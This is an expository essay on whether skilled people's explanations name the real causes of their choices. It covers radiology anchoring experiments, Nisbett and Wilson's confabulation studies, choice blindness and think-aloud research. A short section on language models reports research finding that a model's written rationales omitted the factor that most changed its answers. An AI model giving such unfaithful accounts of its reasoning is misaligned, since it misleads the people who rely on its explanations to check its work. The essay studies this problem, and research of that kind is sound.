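# Can experts explain their own choices? Evidence from human skill and what it suggests for AI rationales

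## What it means for an explanation to track the causes of a choice

A self-explanation is a person's or machine's account of why it made a choice. Skilled people give these accounts as part of their work. Doctors record the grounds for a diagnosis, chess players annotate their games, and fire officers report why they pulled a crew out of a building. Colleagues, courts and students rely on these accounts. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have asked how well such explanations identify the actual causes of a choice. The same question now applies to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which also give reasons for their answers.

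Suppose a radiologist reads the chest film of a one-year-old whose referral note lists fever, cough and rapid breathing. She diagnoses bronchiolitis, a viral inflammation of the small airways. When a colleague asks why, she says the film shows overinflated lungs and thick-looking bronchial walls. Suppose also that she would have called the same film normal if the note had described a healthy child due for an operation. Her answer is honest, but it leaves out the note, which determined her diagnosis.

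Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave four leading pediatric radiologists 50 chest films, 26 of them hard to diagnose. For each hard film, the researchers invented two clinical notes. Two of the radiologists saw the film with a note describing fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other two saw it with a note describing a well child awaiting surgery. The note shifted the diagnosis by between half a point and one point on a six-point scale, and it also changed which signs the radiologists reported seeing. On hard films from healthy children, they reported each sign of bronchiolitis 28% of the time on average when the note described a sick child, and 14% when it described a well one. On films from children who did have the disease, the note made almost no difference to the signs reported,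 but the data were too limited to show whether that contrast was real. Nobody asked the radiologists what had swayed them, so the experiment is not evidence that any of them gave a false account. It does show how a false account could arise, because a doctor may sincerely cite signs that she would not have reported without the note.

The colleague who asks "why" may want a cause, a justification, a description of steps or a teaching rule. A cause is a factor that made a difference to the diagnosis, and here that factor was the note. A justification is a reason that shows the diagnosis is right, whether or not that reason led her to it. Overinflated lungs are an accepted sign of bronchiolitis, so they support the diagnosis even if she would have made it without them. She could also describe her steps by saying that she checked the lung fields first, then the airways, then the heart. That description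 can be accurate without including any cause, if she takes the same steps with every film. If the colleague is a trainee, she could offer a teaching rule, such as "in a feverish infant with overinflated lungs, think of bronchiolitis". The rule is good if trainees who follow it read films better, even if it doesn't resemble anything she does herself.

Medical writing tends to confuse the causes of a diagnosis with its justification. Norman and colleagues point out that textbooks and case reports usually list the features before naming the disease and join the two with "therefore", so the justification reads like a record of how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

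Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). In the entry's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, and she could still defend it in public with an excellent reason that played no part in her decision. In 1963, Donald Davidson built an influential argument on a similar observation, that a person can be aware of having two reasons for doing something and act on only one. We cannot tell which one from how good the reasons are. Davidson argued that the reason the person acted on is the one that caused the action.

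A cause can also be a good justification. Norman and colleagues saw nothing improper in the radiologists' use of the notes, since clinical histories are normally true and informative. The radiologist in the example could have cited the notes without embarrassment.

### When a cited factor counts as a cause

An explanation tracks the causes of a choice when it names the factors that would have changed the choice if they had been different, and leaves out those that would not have. This definition is based on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, which is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In that theory, one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. We can therefore test a cited factor by changing it, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the choice changes.

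An explanation tracks the causes of a choice if it cites every factor that made a difference and no others. It can fail by omitting a cause, by citing a factor that made no difference, or both. Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant who has a good income, lives in a prosperous district and has held the same job for nine years. She would have refused the applicant if the income had been lower or the district poorer, but one year in the job would have done just as well as nine. An explanation that tracks her choice therefore cites the income and the district. Citing only the income omits a cause, citing all three factors adds one that made no difference, and citing the income and the nine years does both.

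Omitting a real cause and citing a factor that had no effect do different kinds of harm. A regulator who never hears about the district cannot object to it, while an applicant who hears about the nine years may stay in a bad job for nothing. A fair test has to count both errors, because an officer with no self-knowledge could avoid the first by reciting the whole file, or the second by saying nothing.

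The counterfactual test is known to fail in some cases, such as when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. The encyclopedia entry on causation describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him; the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. Had she not fired, he would have, and the dictator would have died anyway, so the simple test wrongly implies that her shot did not cause the death. Diagnoses can have the same structure. If the film would have led the radiologist to bronchiolitis whenever the note failed to, then changing the note alone would not change the diagnosis, even on a day when the note led to it. A researcher who changes both factors together will find that at least one of them matters, but not which one mattered that day.

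Choices also vary by chance. Norman and colleagues had three radiologists read the same 50 films twice, a week apart and without notes. In half of the 150 pairs of readings, the radiologist changed their mind about at least three of the five signs. When choices vary this much, a cause has to be a factor without which the choice would have been much less likely, as in Lewis's extension of his definition to chance events. A single trial cannot show how likely the choice would have been without a given factor.

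The experiment is consistent with two causal orders. The note may have led the radiologist to see thick bronchial walls, which then led her to the diagnosis. In that case the walls were a real cause, and she only left out an earlier one. Or the note may have led her straight to the diagnosis, which then influenced how she read the walls. In that case the walls did not contribute to her diagnosis.

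### Four ways to check an account

The most direct check is to change a factor secretly. If diagnoses change with the note, the note is a cause, and an account that omits it is incomplete. Secrecy matters because people who notice a manipulation can correct for it. Norman and colleagues therefore began with seven films whose notes matched them, and never paired an obviously diseased chest with a healthy history. But each radiologist saw each hard film with only one note, so the effect of the notes had to be measured by comparing diagnoses across doctors and films. This comparison establishes that notes sway diagnoses in this group, but not whether the note decided a particular doctor's diagnosis of a particular film.

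Such results may not carry over to other settings, either. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six written cases in the form of referral letters, some of which suggested a right or a wrong diagnosis. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, the suggestions had no reliable effect on accuracy, though interns came up with fewer possible diagnoses after a wrong suggestion (1.4 on average) than after none (1.9). Staal and colleagues think that inexperienced doctors may reason more deliberately and so resist suggestion. That doesn't fit well with the radiology results, where first-year residents were as easily swayed as the experts.

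Another check is to collect many choices and fit a statistical model to them, which psychologists call policy capturing. A regression on several hundred of the loan officer's files would estimate how strongly income, district and years in the job each affected her decisions, and a researcher could compare those weights with the ones she reports. The method handles many factors at once and needs no deception. However, the weights describe a pattern across many cases and don't show how she made any single choice. They are also unreliable when factors are correlated. If most high earners live in prosperous districts, the regression cannot separate the effect of income from that of district. Leaving a factor out of the data is a worse problem. On the hard films in the radiology experiment, the signs that doctors reported correlated with their diagnoses at between 0.65 and 0.86. A model fitted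 to those two measures alone would give the signs a heavy weight and miss the note, which had influenced both.

Researchers can also record eye or body movements while the person chooses. These records are good for testing a person's account of the steps they took. When Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked the eyes of expert chess players, the players' attention stayed on information that fitted their first idea even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. But a gaze record cannot show whether people used what they looked at. Fawver, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, had 21 radiologists read 16 bone and joint cases while wearing eye trackers. Misleading patient histories cut diagnostic accuracy by about 40%, and in most of the errors the doctor had looked straight at the abnormality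 for more than a second. People can also look at a feature without noticing it. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, experts and students alike gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when they were given a verbal description of features plainly visible in the photographs. A gaze record is therefore stronger evidence against a claim about what someone relied on than for it, because a doctor who never looked at a region can hardly have relied on it.

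The last check is the observer comparison, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous in the 1970s. Outsiders get the same information the chooser had and say what they think caused the choice. If the chooser has privileged access, meaning knowledge of her own processes that an informed outsider lacks, she should do better than they do. If they do equally well, her account is no evidence of such access, because she could have produced it from general knowledge of how people decide. She may still have privileged access, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Researchers also need to know the true causes to score the answers, and they must learn them from another check, usually a secret change.

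### Why skill does not guarantee a good account

A definition of expertise should not depend on how well a person talks. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) follows the psychologist Anders Ericsson and defines expertise as domain knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on tasks in that domain. Performance has to be reproducible because a single success may be luck. Their cautionary example is an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. Reputation is also an unreliable guide. According to *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, people whose peers recognise them as experts sometimes do no better than novices on tasks central to their field.

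Nothing in this definition concerns explanation. A chess player rises in the rankings by winning games, and annotating them well adds no points. Learning also improves choices more than explanations of them. Larrick and Feiler stress that expertise grows only where people get prompt and accurate feedback. A radiologist may find out within days whether the child had bronchiolitis, but she will almost never find out whether the film or the note decided her reading. Her diagnoses can therefore improve for decades while nothing corrects her beliefs about how she makes them.

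Practice may widen the gap between how experts explain their choices and what caused them. As steps become automatic, Larrick and Feiler write, experts struggle to describe what they are doing, and researchers who tried to build computer models of expert judgement found that the experts' own reports were often incomplete or even wrong. Teaching is a separate skill, and great expertise can make it harder by taking the expert further from the novice's point of view. Experts who think aloud typically mention more and better cues than novices and explain themselves more coherently. This is good evidence that they know their subject, and it probably makes for better justifications, but a coherent explanation can still be wrong about what caused the choice.

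### Language models and their rationales

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It handles text in small pieces, each about as long as a short word. In one forward pass, the model runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a long answer takes thousands of passes.

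A model generates its rationale, the reasons it writes for an answer, by the same process as the answer itself. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it, because the answer is already part of the text from which the model generates the rationale. A rationale written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, becomes input to every later forward pass and so can shape the answer. But the computation inside those passes may instead determine the answer in some other way.

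Researchers call a rationale faithful to the extent that it tracks the causes of the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard, that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" to the question changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation must mention the secrecy, and if the answer stays the same, it must leave the secrecy out.

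Models are easier to check than doctors in one respect, because a researcher can put two versions of a question to the same model as often as needed, with no memory of one affecting its answer to the other. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* with questions from medical licensing exams. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused fluids and meals, and asked for the best long-term treatment. The researchers had a second model remove one piece of information at a time, and collected 50 responses per question from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model made by Anthropic. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the answers, but the explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, each of which had less than a third of that effect.

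## How people give false reasons without noticing

People also leave out things that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments, added a series of small ones and drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice, and sometimes they don't know that the stimulus was there or that their own opinion has changed. Second, when they explain themselves anyway, they may be applying a theory about what usually causes what rather than remembering what went on in their minds. Third, when their explanation is right, it is because the theory happened to fit the case.

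The claim about right answers is by far the boldest of these, and most of the later debate is about it. The claim about errors has held up better. Psychologists call a false account a confabulation when the person giving it doesn't realize they made it up.

### Missing a real cause, naming an idle one

The best-known experiment came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson set up clothing displays in shops, presented as a consumer survey, and tried unsuccessfully to manipulate how the garments smelled, but found an effect of position. In one study, 378 passers-by judged which of four different nightgowns was the best quality. In another, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured the item furthest to the right, and people chose the rightmost stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer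 asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier had used in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and people had to tie the ends together. Most soon thought of lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but few thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past, and the person typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had got the idea, people said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

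Some participants first saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that even the people who named the right hint may have been guessing. The inference is reasonable, though a person might remember a real influence correctly until a more plausible one is present.

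In one of their own experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight prompts doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked outright, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports didn't match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one word the number who did was 2.44 times the number the prompt had probably influenced.

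Some of the students' explanations in the word-pair study may have been correct. If 10% of students name the target without a prompt and 20% with one, then about half of the prompted students who named it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation, though the data cannot show which students they were. Nisbett and Wilson concede something similar, writing that their participants may often have been right that some other factor mattered more.

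People also named factors that had not affected them. Ninety students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a graphic description of the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the emotional impact. Average impact ratings with and without the description differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But most of the students who watched the documentary out of focus correctly said that the blur had made no difference.

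People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain a judgment. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. His accent and appearance were the same in both, but most of the students who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those students said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had actually lowered their opinion of those traits. The radiologists in Norman and colleagues' experiment could have made the same mistake about the signs they saw on the films.

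### Reasons inferred from plausibility

In these errors, people gave reasons that sounded plausible. Knit and sheerness are more plausible reasons to prefer a stocking than its place on a table, and the noise of a power saw is a plausible reason to enjoy a film less. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice judge which of the available factors would most plausibly have produced it, and report that one. Their example is somebody who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, settled on that answer, and checked his own memory only to make sure that the people he most disliked hadn't been there.

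People draw the theories behind such judgements from several sources. Their culture may supply an explicit rule, such as stopping when the light changes, or a looser understanding, such as that flowers please people. They may have noticed a pattern in their own lives, like being grumpy after a bad round of golf. When they have none of these, they look for a cause that resembles the effect. These theories can lead to correct explanations. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly give the blow as his reason, because it was both memorable and a plausible cause of dislike.

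The same process can therefore produce both accurate and inaccurate reports, and Nisbett and Wilson predicted when each would occur. They expected reports to be accurate when the real cause is plausible, comes easily to mind, and has few plausible rivals. They expected errors when the cause is the order in which things appeared, the setting, or something that didn't happen, such as a greeting. People should also overlook small causes of large effects. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours. Explanations should become more stereotyped after a delay, because people forget the real influences but remember their theories about causes.

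Plausibility may also explain why a confabulation feels like an honest report. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people feel confident in an explanation when they can easily think of a few salient, plausible causes, even if those causes are false. People have private knowledge of their own histories, sensations and plans, so they can easily assume that they also observe how they make decisions. Experience does little to correct them. An insomniac who blames stress but then sleeps soundly during an extremely stressful week can conclude that the stress wore him out.

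Nisbett and Wilson could not show that people lack access to their own thinking by citing errors alone, because people sometimes explain their thinking correctly. They also needed a reason to discount the correct reports. The comparison with observers provided one, because a correct report that an outsider can match is not evidence of inside knowledge.

Nisbett had run such a comparison with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file answered general questions,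 such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

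The readers were almost perfectly accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated with the true effects at 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's prediction.

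Each correlation is based on group averages for just five factors, so the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose one reader liked the applicant more for spilling her coffee, another liked her less for it, and both knew this. Their reactions would cancel out in the average, and so would their accurate reports. The method can detect beliefs that a whole group shares, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether individuals know things about themselves that others don't.

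### Catching a single false reason

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose epilepsy had been treated by cutting the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that join the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture shown briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. A picture shown to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

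The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow, so the chicken shed cannot have been why his left hand went to the shovel, yet he gave that reason without hesitation. Unlike the stocking study, this case shows that one person's reason for one choice was false, because the researchers controlled what information reached the speaking hemisphere. However, few people have had the operation, and a cut that removes the information might produce a kind of error that an intact brain seldom makes.

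Studies of choice blindness provided similar evidence from ordinary people. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. They addressed this gap with a method that used sleight of hand. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked the participant to explain the preference while looking at it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

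Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even after adding every switch they claimed in later interviews to have spotted. Participants noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but switches between very dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than switches between similar ones. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a switch.

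The participants then explained choices they had not made. Independent raters compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, and no more nervous laughter. Some of the reasons must be false, as when someone who picked a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations still gave the reason for the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. Most explanations fitted either face, so we cannot tell from them whether the reasons were false.

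The reasons people give for their real choices look and sound the same as those they give after a switch, so fluency, detail and confidence are poor guides to whether a reason is true. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that reasons for real choices are confabulated too, but that doesn't follow from the similarity, since a real banknote can look identical to a forged one. The switch also gives people a false belief about which face they chose, so they look for reasons in the wrong picture. Their failure is therefore partly in remembering the choice, and only partly in explaining it.

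Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out another possible explanation for the low detection rates, that participants noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. The researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and asked outright whether the participant had noticed anything like it. But Johansson and colleagues accept that a forced choice at the moment of the switch would probably have produced more detections, and that most people would have caught the switches if asked to look for them.

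The effect also occurs with tastes, smells and political opinions. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let people taste two jams or smell two teas, then swapped the samples before asking them to try their favourite again and explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, Hall and Johansson altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign, and 92% of participants accepted and endorsed the reversed opinions. Giving false reasons may also affect later choices. When Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, participants more often chose faces they had initially rejected.

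### What the critics got right

The first major reply was *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). In it, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental "process" that people supposedly cannot report, and that they state their position in a form no evidence could refute. The objection has force. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the professor in Maier's puzzle pictured monkeys, and that the image may have helped him, but they class it as an intermediate result and not as part of the process. If anything a person reports counts as a "result" because it was reported, then nobody could ever report a process, and the claim is true by definition.

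Smith and Miller also found that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. The observer comparison rested mainly on that experiment, so the boldest of the three conclusions lost much of its support.

Their other objection is that these experiments define a cause as a difference between groups, while each participant belongs to only one group. A student who watched the film with the saw running never watched it without, so she could not have observed how the noise affected her rating. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, remarks ironically that people fail to name the variable the experimenter manipulated, and so we conclude that they don't understand their own behaviour. This is a good defence of the participants,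 since introspection could hardly supply what they were asked for. It is a weaker defence of their explanations, because an account that omits a factor that changed the choice fails to track the causes, even if the person giving it is not to blame.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, thought that demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the researcher wants to hear, could explain much of the data. They also thought the observer comparison was confounded. Psychologists were already comparing participants with people who had only heard the experiment described. If both groups give the same answers, participants may simply be giving the answers the situation suggests. Agreement between readers and observers could therefore reflect either shared theories, as Nisbett and Wilson supposed, or a shared sense of what one ought to say.

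The most thorough later critique is by Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They argue that a test of awareness should be reliable, come as soon as possible after the choice, give people good conditions for remembering, and ask about information that was relevant to the choice. In their view, the stocking study fails the relevance requirement. Shoppers generally inspected the pairs from left to right. If shoppers preferred each pair to the one before unless it was worse, then with identical stockings they would choose the rightmost pair without ever considering position. Newell and Shanks write that claiming position unconsciously influenced a shopper is like claiming that someone who views one flat a day and takes Thursday's was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

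Nobody asked the shoppers whether they followed that rule, but if they did, their answers were partly right. Quality was a real cause, because they would have rejected a visibly worse pair on the right. The order of inspection was also a cause, and they left it out. Anyone who said that the chosen pair had a finer knit was describing a difference that didn't exist. Even so, on Newell and Shanks's reading, the explanations were much closer to the truth than the usual account suggests.

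Newell and Shanks also cite three experiments from the 1980s in which people predicted the influences on their own behaviour better than observers did. These count against the claim that self-reports are never better than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Wilson's account allows for such results, because they accepted that people sometimes do better by knowing private facts about their history, attention or intentions. But somebody who wants to know why a doctor made a diagnosis has little reason to care whether she observed her own thought process or remembers what she was attending to, since either way she knows something her colleagues don't.

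In a commentary printed with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher argues that identical stockings make confabulation almost inevitable. Shoppers have no good reason to choose one pair over another, so any reason they give must be wrong. The philosopher compares judging introspection by such cases to judging colour vision in the dark. This is a fair warning about applying the stocking result to experts, who usually have some evidence to guide their choices. It applies less well to the faces, which differed plainly. The philosopher also counts hard cases, where the evidence doesn't settle the matter, as poor conditions for judging introspection, but these are often the cases in which colleagues and courts most want an expert's reasons.

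The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and denies that the stocking study tests introspection at all. It argues that introspection can at most reveal a decision process, not its causes, and that researchers who ask people about causes have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't change how reliable people's answers to "Why did you choose that?" are. People answer that question, which is about causes, by remembering and reasoning after the event. Ericsson and Simon's reply, that thoughts spoken aloud during a task are better evidence than reasons given later, is more relevant to the reliability of those answers.

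Some researchers do not accept that weak tests explain most of the findings. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that the case for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They add that, given how the mind is built, people's reports of their thinking are likely to differ from the thinking itself. Wilson and Dunn (2004) take a similar view in their review *Self-Knowledge*, which holds that much of the mind is closed to introspection even when people have no motive to hide anything from themselves.

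### Professionals in their own field

Nisbett and Wilson's theory is more favourable to experts than its reputation suggests. They looked at policy-capturing studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The reviewers of those studies had stressed how badly the weights experts stated matched the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that the two matched at all, since they had found almost no other evidence of accurate self-report. They explained the match by saying that these professions teach explicit rules about what should count. A clinician who has learned that a high score on a schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness will cite the score as her reason, and will usually be right, because she follows the rule.

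An expert's account should therefore be most accurate when her field has clear rules and she follows them, and least accurate when something outside the rules influenced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking a stockbroker what weights he uses and what weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses, then checking whether the second answer predicts his own choices as well as the first. The question remains open, and Morris and colleagues reported in 2025 that people can describe with some accuracy how they weigh the features of everyday options.

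Few experiments have secretly changed a professional's information within her own field and then asked for her reasons. The choice-blindness studies described above used members of the public, and so did McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. Their 100 participants detected at most 37.2% of switches in their pension choices. Professionals might do better. Johansson and colleagues note that people are more likely to notice changes to things they know a lot about.

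None of these figures measures how often people confabulate. A missed switch is a failure to notice, and the explanation that follows may be false, vague or even a true memory of the original choice. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The experiments establish that people can sincerely give false reasons, with no loss of confidence, in ordinary circumstances, but they don't measure how often a doctor or an engineer does so at work. Estimating that would require a fair sample of professional decisions whose causes were already known.

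The closest thing to a direct test is a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and value it, after giving them different listing prices for the same property. Both groups gave higher valuations when the listing price was higher. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment, found an even stronger effect on professional agents, whose estimates moved by about two-thirds of the gap between a high and a low price. According to Daniel Kahneman's account of the 1987 study in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents denied it. The agents may not have noticed its influence, but their professional standing depends on valuing houses independently of the asking price, so some may have noticed and preferred not to say.

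## Thinking aloud compared with explaining afterwards

The estate agents who denied that the listing price had swayed them were describing valuations they had already made. A researcher could instead have asked them to think aloud as they walked round the house. Psychologists call thoughts spoken during a task a concurrent report, and an account given afterwards a retrospective report. The main case for treating the two differently comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), later expanded into a book, *Protocol Analysis*. Ericsson and Simon's theory treats thinking as a kind of information processing. They argued that a psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how they come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance.

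### What a person can put into words

The theory starts with short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to. It has room for only about four chunks, or familiar patterns, and new material soon pushes out the old. Someone adding 3 and 4 may have "3", "4", "plus" and "7" in short-term memory. She can say any of these aloud but can't say how she got to 7, because adults retrieve such sums from long-term memory and only the result reaches their attention.

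Some of what people attend to also enters long-term memory, though Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new chunk takes eight to ten seconds. People can try to retrieve it later, but they may fail or recall something similar from another occasion.

Other steps never reach attention. People recognise a familiar face or word in a fraction of a second and are aware only of the result. The same is true of heavily practised steps. Ericsson and Simon compared practice to compiling a computer program, which typically makes the program run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results.

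A person can say a thought aloud while she is attending to it. Once it has faded, she has to retrieve it from memory and may fill gaps with guesses. If she never attended to it, she has nothing to remember, and whatever she says about it is an inference.

### Why giving reasons changes the thinking

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation by how much work comes between the thought and the words. At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person voices it. At Level 2, the thought has some other form, such as the position of a tile in a sliding puzzle, and she has to find words for it. This may slow her down but should not change the order of her thoughts. At Level 3, she has to do extra work, such as selecting only thoughts of a certain kind, or producing a description or reason she would not otherwise have thought of.

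Giving reasons changes people's thinking because they often act without a reason in mind and have to work one out. They then continue the task with these new thoughts in mind. In 1962, Gagné and Smith tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up by other researchers, people who stated their reasons silently to themselves saved as many moves as those who spoke, so the benefit came from finding reasons rather than from talking.

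Explaining may change experts' judgements too. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgements, and some had to explain their thinking during the second. Explaining made the task two or three times as long. Equations fitted to these psychologists' judgements in one series also predicted those in the other less well than they did for psychologists who worked silently both times, which suggests that explaining changed how much weight they gave each cue. An expert who justifies each judgement as she makes it may therefore be describing a judgement she would not ordinarily have made.

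In *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, van de Wiel (2017) therefore advises researchers who study professionals to word their instructions so that participants are not tempted to explain or justify anything to the experimenter.

### One sum, reported both ways

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend multiplying 24 by 36 mentally as practice for thinking aloud. They list typical fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Each number corresponds to a step, though the fragments don't amount to an explanation. Six times 4 is 24, so the person keeps the 4 and carries the 2. Six times 2 is 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the two products add up to 864.

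Suppose a woman says these things while multiplying, and the experimenter then asks her, "Why did you do it that way?" The table shows how Ericsson and Simon's theory would treat her remarks and some answers she might give to the question.

| What she says | When | Is it evidence of how she did this sum? |
|---|---|---|
| "Carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "seven twenty" | During the sum | Yes. She was attending to these numbers. |
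| "Let's see" | During the sum | Only of a pause to direct her attention. |
| "I had 144, and then I got 720" | Seconds afterwards | Yes, though she may have forgotten or altered something. |
| "I always break a number into tens and units" | When asked why | Weak at best. She could know this about herself without remembering this sum. |
| "It's the safest way to avoid mistakes" | When asked why | No, unless she had this thought while multiplying. |
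| "I'd have done 25 times 36 the same way" | When asked why | No. She has no memory of a sum she never did. |

Her general remarks are weak evidence of what she did, because she could have made them without remembering anything about this sum. They may well be true, and the one about safety is a reasonable justification of her method.

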